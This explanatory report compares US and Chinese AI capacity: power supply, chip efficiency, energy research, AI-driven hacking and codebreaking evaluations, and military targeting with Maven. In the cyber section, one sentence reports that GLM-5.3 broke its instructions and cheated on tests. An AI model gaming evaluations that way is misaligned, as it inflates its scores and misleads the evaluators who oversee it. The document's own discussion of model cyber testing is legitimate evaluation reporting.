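China's supply is also growing much faster. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* that China's electricity demand rose by 5.2 percent in 2025. That increase of more than 500 TWh exceeds what all the world's data centres used. China's energy regulator reported over 400 gigawatts of new wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added about 53 gigawatts of large power plants of every kind. Wind and solar plants usually run well below full capacity, so this comparison somewhat overstates China's lead.

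The data-centre figures below come from Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report from April:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total electricity demand, 2025 | 2% | 5.2% |
| Expected growth, 2026 | close to 2% | 5.5% |
| Data centres' electricity use, 2025 | 224 TWh | 117 TWh |
| Expected data-centre use, 2030 | 426 TWh | 277 TWh |
| Power capacity of data-centre computing equipment, 2025 | 39 GW | 19 GW |

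Data centres caused around half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In China, they caused about 3 percent of the growth. The data centre boom is straining the American grid but has little effect on China's.

### What delays power for American data centres

A developer can build a data centre in a year or two, but the equipment to power it often takes longer. Spencer and Singh report waits of two to three years for transformers and about five years for gas turbines. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, because the grid operator must study whether each project would overload the system and what upgrades it would require. Connection queues also contain many projects that nobody will build.

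Residents can stop a project too. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition over electricity bills and the environment blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas, but they have to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they use. This is because a data centre's demand can swing by half within a second, and a site off the grid needs spare generators for breakdowns. Turbines are also scarce, with orders up 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Only about a fifth of such projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building.

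The approach does work for a company willing to take legal risks. SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it with gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that the company may have put the turbines there to get faster approval. The site's first large cluster of chips was running less than eight months after builders started clearing land. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. According to Cleanview, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. Cleanview counted 59 of them in satellite images from May.

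The United States is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips require, as well as power. Until the end of 2027, the world's factories can make enough of this memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Faster grid connections would therefore help individual American companies more than they would increase the world's total supply of compute.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

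Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills, because utilities normally spread the cost of new plants and lines over all their customers. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed an agreement to prevent this, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* sets out five commitments:

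- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres, at their own cost
- pay for all the grid upgrades that the data centres need
- negotiate separate electricity rates, and pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use them
- hire and train local people
- help keep the grid reliable, where possible by lending their backup generators during shortages

The third commitment matters because data centres often request a bigger connection than they need at first, and some never use all of it. Without such a rule, households could have to pay for a power plant that a utility built to meet demand that never came.

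In a proclamation the same day, Trump (2026) declared that the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States", but they remain voluntary. Sceptics pointed out that the companies could not deliver the promise alone, because state regulators, utilities and their customers jointly determine power prices. The White House has since signed up utilities, developers and governors, more than 300 organisations in all, but this has added no penalty for breaking the pledge. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* notes that the pledge largely resembles special rates for big users that 25 utilities had already introduced or proposed. Those rates probably protect households better, since they bind customers once a regulator approves them.

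The pledge settles who pays for new supply, but a company that buys its own turbine still joins a five-year queue. That queue may get longer because seven of the world's richest companies have promised to bring new supply. The pledge would shorten delays mainly by reducing local opposition.

### Whether abundant power makes up for scarce chips

China is using cheap green energy to ease its chip shortage, according to China Money Network's *China’s Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report. The claim has some merit, because Chinese chips need more energy for the same work and a country with plenty of power can supply it. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, plans nearly 90 data centres.

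The best test so far is a study of Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably in each building. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual chip for comparison, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

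Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Even the top of the range would be only 13 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site's power and building dates:

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
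| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| From clearing land to first compute | 20 months | under 8 months |

Huawei's chips therefore need about 2.5 times as much power for the same compute. These are estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about one in five of its power figures is off by more than a factor of 1.4. But *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives a similar ratio of 2.6, based on a direct comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's equipment. The building times are harder to compare because Colossus 2 began next to an existing building, but they do show that a good power supply doesn't guarantee a faster start.

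A country's usable compute is the smaller of two amounts: what its chips could do with unlimited power, and what its power could run with unlimited chips. In symbols,

compute = min(N × c, P / e)

where N is the number of chips, c the performance of each, P the available power and e the power needed per unit of compute. If e is 2.5 times as large in China, China needs 2.5 gigawatts to match one American gigawatt. If it has only enough chips to use one gigawatt, it gets 40 percent of the American compute, and the other 1.5 gigawatts add nothing.

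Matching Colossus 2, a single American site, with Huawei's chips would take about 2.3 gigawatts, or 30 TWh a year including cooling. China's electricity demand grows by that much in about three weeks. It would also take roughly 1.46 million Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, less than two thirds of the number needed.

Other evidence supports this. About a quarter of the server racks in the Horinger area are empty, though some may be empty only because they are new. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips around the world because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Senior Chinese officials, including Xi, have warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many.

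Official figures show Inner Mongolia's computing capacity growing rapidly from a low base. It nearly quadrupled in under two years to 363,000 petaflops, according to 闫 (2026), in *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, a common measure for AI, the whole region has the compute of about 363,000 H100s, a third of Colossus 2's. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each of these chips has about half the compute of an H100, so the cluster would add roughly as much compute as Horinger has.

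Cheap power saves an AI data centre little money. An advanced centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. Supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,200, so even free electricity would cut the total by only about 5 percent. China's larger advantage is that it can connect a new site without a long wait, which will matter a great deal if it ever has enough chips.

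China is unlikely to overtake the United States in compute before 2029. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of memory, its chip output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, if it learns to make the most advanced chips just as American companies face worse power shortages.

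China could supply enough electricity to match the growth in American computing. The IEA expects American data centres to add 42 gigawatts of computing equipment between 2025 and 2030. At today's efficiency, China would need about 105 gigawatts of equipment to match this. Even running nonstop, that equipment and its cooling would use only about as much electricity as China's demand normally adds in two and a half years. American power shortages therefore matter more the longer the race lasts. They would matter little if AI automated research by 2027, but Ding expects the contest to take decades.

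### What AI has done for energy technology

The Genesis Mission's energy challenges include cheaper and faster nuclear construction, fusion power and a larger grid. The results so far are real but early:

| Field | Demonstrated | Still a target |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor design | Faster simulations and help with drafting licensing documents | A reactor that costs less or opens sooner because of AI |
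| Fusion control | AI has steered the hot fuel in experimental machines | A plant that sells electricity |
| Grid operation | Better forecasts and early warning of equipment failures | Much more capacity from existing lines, and faster connections |
| Materials | Researchers have made and tested some of AI's suggestions | A battery or solar cell in mass production |

Fusion control is the most striking of these. A tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold a gas hotter than the sun's core, and a control system has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained an AI in a simulator and then let it control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held the gas in several shapes, including two separate blobs at once. Two years later, a team led from Princeton trained an AI to predict a common instability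 up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer away from it. But control is only one obstacle, and nobody has yet shown that the walls of a commercial plant would survive years of bombardment by neutrons. Only long experiments can settle that.

Microsoft and a US national laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million candidates for a battery material to 18, then built a working test battery that needed up to 70 percent less lithium. The search took days, while chemists might have spent years on it. A car maker would still want to know whether the battery lasts a thousand charges and whether a factory can make it cheaply.

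The grid is the easiest place to use AI because the equipment is already there and mainly needs software. According to the IEA, known uses of AI across the economy could save 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, though this is not a forecast. A better frontier model would not fix the lack of digital skills, which energy companies told the agency was their biggest obstacle, or extend open-data policies, which cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

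Energy companies have also ordered hardware because of the AI boom. By the end of 2025, data-centre operators had agreements covering 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 a year earlier. None of these reactors is expected to open before about 2030. AI companies are helping energy technology as customers, and this may matter more than the help their models provide.

### Who would build it

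China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and around three quarters of its batteries, and is building close to half of the nuclear reactors now under construction. The United States is stronger in gas turbines, which it makes along with Germany and Japan. Even American data centres depend on Chinese industry, because their power electronics and the batteries that smooth their demand use materials largely from China.

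The United States has invented energy technologies before and then lost the lead in making them. Bell Labs built the first practical solar cell in 1954, and in the 1990s researchers in Texas discovered the material used in today's cheapest electric car batteries. Chinese companies now dominate both industries because they built the factories and kept lowering costs as they gained experience.

An AI discovery in solar power would have to be large to stand out against the ordinary fall in prices. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and at the present rate the next doubling will take about four years. A new material that made panels 20 percent cheaper would therefore be worth about four years of ordinary progress. This is a large gain, but a country without factories would have to license the material to a manufacturer elsewhere,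 probably in China.

Nuclear power gives a similar result. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build, while Chinese reactors typically take about six. If designing and licensing a new type took four years in either country, the first reactor would be ready after 14 years in the United States and ten in China. AI that made this stage ten times as fast in the United States would cut the American total to 10.4 years, close to China's. But later reactors of the same design skip that stage, so each would still take ten years in the United States and six in China. To narrow that gap, AI would have to speed up construction, through better planning, factory-made parts or robots.

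A country that leads in AI but lacks manufacturing can probably produce energy patents, software and some profitable companies, but it probably can't lead in energy. Fusion is the most plausible exception, because no country has an established fusion industry yet. A fusion breakthrough might let the United States build the first factories as well as the first plant, though China is also investing heavily in fusion.

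Where companies manufacture the first successful discoveries is a better test than the number of discoveries. If an AI-designed battery goes into mass production in Ohio and stays competitive for several years, the sceptical view is wrong. If the first factory is in China, or American production moves there once the design is public, batteries will have followed the same path as solar power. In nuclear power, the third and fourth reactors of a new American design will be better evidence than the first, because by then any saving has to come from building faster.

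## What a head start is worth in cyber operations, codebreaking and war

A few months' lead in AI could be worth more in security than in business, because a spy or an army can use that time to do things a rival cannot undo. Hacking is the best area to test this, since the British government's AISI has measured American and Chinese models on simulated attacks. There is much less evidence about AI in war, so we have to rely partly on the history of earlier weapons.

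### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

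Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the lead for defence. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. They were to find and fix as many flaws as they could before attackers got a comparable model, which Anthropic expected would be soon.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The network had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the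 test is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-protected targets.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns against confusing the ability to discover a flaw with the ability to turn it into a working attack, or exploit. An attacker needs an exploit, but a defender can usually fix a flaw without writing one, so a model that was good only at discovery would help defenders more than attackers. Mythos Preview was good at both, and DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model could turn 72 percent of the flaws it identified into exploits.

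### What Firefox did with early access

With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed security flaws much faster than before. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. At the 2025 rate, that many fixes would have taken about 17 months. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in a single new version of Firefox, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them.

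SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, because Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three. Mozilla's later breakdown suggests otherwise, although attackers normally have to combine several serious flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection and take over a computer. SecurityWeek also reported Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found all of them, so the model's advantage was finding so many so quickly.

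According to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". There is a good argument for this, because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves attackers little to use. But more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and a volunteer project or a small maker of hospital software has nobody to spare. Not all of the improvement depended on exclusive access, since Mozilla's fixes had already risen to 60 or 70 a month in February and March, when it was using an older Claude model that anyone could buy.

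### Three weeks, then about five months

Mythos Preview's lead over other American companies' models lasted about three weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, noted on 30 April that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a company that holds back its own model can't stop competitors from reaching the same ability as they improve their models' programming.

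Chinese developers took longer:

| American model | Model that came close | Time between them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | about 3 weeks | AISI's tests |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (August) | about 4 months, plus two weeks before the planned release of the weights | Zhipu's scores and Anthropic's tests |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | about 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights | AISI's tests |

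The evidence for GLM-5.3's hacking ability is somewhat mixed. Zhipu reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent. But Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, and its claims for the previous version, GLM-5.2, had been generous. Zhipu placed that version between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

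Outside testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete exploits on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as close to Mythos Preview, the American model, which suggests it was still slightly behind. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks but also break its instructions. Such cheating can make a model's test score overstate its skill.

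AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 is better evidence, because an outsider ran both models on the same new networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the first network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. This difference does not show that Kimi is better, because a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would succeed in at least three of ten attempts about a third of the time.

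Moonshot's progress was fast. In July its earlier model, Kimi K3, had scored 32.2 percent in a British and American study in which leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot said it had put limits on hacking by its upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42.

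American models improved in the meantime. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore concludes that the gap has "broadly held" at four to seven months, while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

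### What lasts after the lead has gone

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". Each flaw that developers have fixed, in software that users have updated, is a permanent gain for defenders, because attackers who later got an equally good model can't exploit it. But finding flaws is faster than fixing them. In late August more than 100 companies warned that defenders had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

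Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios reported that the AI company Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped American models from helping. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, which should reduce this problem without opening its strongest models to everyone.

Attackers gain permanently in a different way, because a spy who copies a ministry's files still has them after the ministry repairs its software, and may have left another way back in. A government with exclusive use of a model like Mythos Preview for five months could steal a great deal. It is not publicly known whether any government did so.

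A stockpile of secret software flaws keeps its value only until someone else finds them. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 previously unknown flaws and the exploits for them. They remained usable for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found only about 6 percent of a stockpile within a year. If AI made everyone's search ten times as fast, the average would fall to about eight months. A leading cyber power would then have to keep finding new flaws to preserve its position. It might stay ahead, but only if it still had better models, or more people and compute to run them.

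### The cryptography announcements

Codebreaking depends even more on secrecy. Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a shortcut can read other people's messages for as long as those people don't know about it and keep using the same method.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that his colleagues at IBM knew of a powerful codebreaking method by 1974. They kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, partly to preserve an American advantage over other countries. Academic researchers published the method around 1990, so the lead lasted about 16 years.

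AI laboratories began to report results of this kind in 2026. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither result affected systems in use. In November Anthropic published further results about lattice cryptography, a newer approach meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that these results did not break the US standards based on that approach.

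In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that now protect the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not disclose which algorithms were affected or how they had found the weaknesses. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

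On 2 December, the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same change (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses of the old ones. Officials struggled to convey urgency without causing panic. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

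The discoveries are hard to judge from outside. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack that runs in a few hours by running it themselves. Checking a result that only makes an attack somewhat faster takes much more expert attention. Outsiders can do neither while the methods are secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency has at least confirmed that a previously undisclosed discovery exists, according to statements collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

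Two companies made discoveries independently within months of each other, and this is the most important detail for the race. IBM and the NSA could expect to keep a secret for years because very few people were working on the problem. A government that kept the new weaknesses secret for its own spies to use would have to assume that a Chinese laboratory might find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI hint at this when they write that "American labs are not the only research labs". By warning people, they also revealed to rivals that the weaknesses existed, but not where to find them.

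### Why a new standard doesn't protect old messages

Replacing a broken encryption method ends the codebreaker's lead over future messages, but the codebreaker can still read any that were already recorded. According to the NSA's notice, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they are able to.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the number of years until its owner has switched to safe encryption, and z the number of years until an adversary can break the old kind. The owner has a problem if

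x + y > z

Suppose a foreign ministry sends messages that must stay secret for ten years, and a rival will be able to break the ministry's current encryption two years from now. If the ministry takes five years to switch to new encryption, the rival will be able to read everything it recorded in that time, including messages that should have stayed secret for another ten years. If the ministry switches in six months, it exposes only six months of new messages, along with whatever the rival recorded earlier. Switching faster helps a great deal, but no switch could be fast enough to protect every message, because the ten years of required secrecy are already longer than the two years until the rival can break the encryption. A short lead in codebreaking can therefore have lasting effects, provided the leader has recorded the right messages.

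Green thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at a fortunate time. In a passage Willison quotes, he points out that the world is already replacing its old algorithms, so people can test the new ones before depending on them. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

Restricting the research is more controversial. On 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to curb such work, according to Martin. But the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A block would probably help for a few months while the big networks switch, but after that it would mostly prevent honest researchers from finding the next weakness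 first.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, for just over four years. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

American estimates of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw wartime research, had written in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. They were right, but in 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry, but he underestimated what a government would do to get them once it had made the bomb its top priority.

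Spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. But Holloway (1994) estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. The country already had excellent physicists, and it knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Finding enough uranium was a bigger obstacle, much as chips are a bigger obstacle than ideas for Chinese AI companies today.

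The atomic monopoly gave Washington little power over Moscow. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether his American counterpart had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe over the next three years. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States moved bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

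Part of the explanation is that the United States had very few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Stalin also doubted that Truman would destroy Soviet cities over anything less than a major war. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) studied many later disputes and found that nuclear weapons helped countries deter attacks but did little to help them force concessions.

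Some historians give the monopoly more credit. It probably made American leaders more willing to promise to defend their allies. It may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody can tell what Stalin would have done without it.

A lead in AI could be more or less useful than the American lead in nuclear weapons. A government can use AI in small steps, such as stealing a file or disabling a radar, without killing a city's population, so its threats might be easier to carry out and therefore more believable. But the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, while Moonshot took four months to match Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. The United States could do little with its four-year monopoly, so it would have to use a lead of months much more effectively.

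### Money, organisation and military innovation

A country can get a new technology first and still lack an army that can use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on new technology at the Pentagon, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that two things decide who adopts a military innovation: how much money it takes and how far an armed force must change its organisation to use it.

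| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly, so nobody keeps an advantage for long | Suicide bombing, which new militant groups adopted while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not |
| Expensive | Nuclear weapons, which a state could acquire if it was rich or determined enough | Aircraft carriers, which very few navies have mastered |

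Aircraft carriers show why the inventor may not benefit most. Britain built the first ship with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force, not the navy, controlled the aircraft. The American and Japanese navies kept control of their own aircraft, experimented more and were ahead by the Second World War. The American lead in carriers has now lasted about 80 years. Other countries know what a carrier looks like, but training the crews and building a navy around them takes decades.

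Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies the theory to AI, which he considers more like electricity or the combustion engine than a particular weapon. If military AI grows out of commercial products, he expects it to spread fast and the first mover's advantage to be short. He expects systems with no civilian use to spread more slowly. Ding makes a similar argument about economies, but focuses on the supply of engineers rather than the willingness of armed forces to reorganise.

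On this theory, AI is easy to acquire but hard to put to use. Copying a model is fairly cheap, and an open-weight model is free to download. But connecting it to satellites, aircraft and commanders, and training thousands of people to know when to trust it, requires the kind of organisational change that slowed the adoption of carriers. An army with a slightly worse model could easily get more out of AI than a rival if it were better organised.

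### Maven in the Iran war

The American military began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts go through drone video. It grew into a system, now supplied by Palantir, that combines many kinds of intelligence and suggests targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

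That is about one target every 86 seconds. David Deptula, one of the planners of the 1991 air war against Iraq, counted roughly 150 targets on its first day. AI does not account for all of the increase. Most bombs in 1991 were unguided, so several aircraft often attacked a single target, while one aircraft can now hit several. The public figures don't show how many targets the same forces could have struck without Maven.

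One of the strikes in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can say how much each cause contributed.

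Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but the model's role in the strike is also unclear. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

The speed alone doesn't prove that people skipped the checks. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 167 hours, which seven reviewers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. But a reviewer who relies on the same outdated photograph as the software will make the same mistake. If 1 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong, a force that strikes 15 targets a day will hit a wrong one about once a week, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit ten a day. A faster system therefore needs more accurate data to keep the number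 of mistakes constant, and a better language model cannot tell from an outdated photograph that a building has since become a school.

### Whether the same advantage would work against a peer

Iran was militarily weaker than the United States, and Israeli attacks in 2024 and 2025 had already destroyed much of its air defence, so American aircraft and drones could watch and strike large parts of the country. China could jam or shoot down the sensors that supply a system like Maven, attack its communications and feed it false targets. It could also use its own AI to choose American targets.

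In a war over Taiwan, the United States would run short of weapons before it ran short of targets. *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (Jones 2023), a CSIS study, estimated that it would use up some types of long-range precision missiles in less than a week. An AI system that found twice as many targets would then be of little use, but one that picked the right targets would be very valuable. AI does not make missiles, and China has a larger manufacturing industry than the United States for replacing them.

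The history of Maven also suggests that the advantage depends little on having the newest model. Nine years passed between the start of the project and the war. A Chinese army with a similar system and a model eight months older would probably be almost as fast. If China has no such system, it could be years behind even with an equally good model. Outsiders know too little about China's targeting systems to say which is closer to the truth. The Chinese armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had far less practice, which may be a bigger handicap than any difference in AI.

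The war in Iran is therefore good evidence that AI can help a strong military attack a weaker one faster. But it provides very little evidence about whether AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran lacked.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A country with a lead in AI would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation before it could impose its will on a nuclear power. It might find and destroy the weapons before launch, cut the links between leaders and launchers, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

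Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), before the current AI boom, that accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Mobile launchers survive mainly by hiding, and AI could plausibly help find them because it can search far more images than human analysts can. Submarines are harder to find, but the US Navy managed to follow Soviet missile submarines during parts of the Cold War.

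The difficulty is that an attack has to be almost perfect. Let N be the number of warheads the victim has, p the share the attacker destroys on the ground or at sea, and d the share of the rest it shoots down. The number that arrive is, on average,

N × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

For a country with 200 warheads:

| Destroyed before launch | Shot down in flight | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10 |
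| 95% | 80% | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 |

An attack that works 95 percent of the time would be a remarkable achievement, but the attacker would still lose two cities. Even in the last row, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 18 percent if each warhead's fate is independent.

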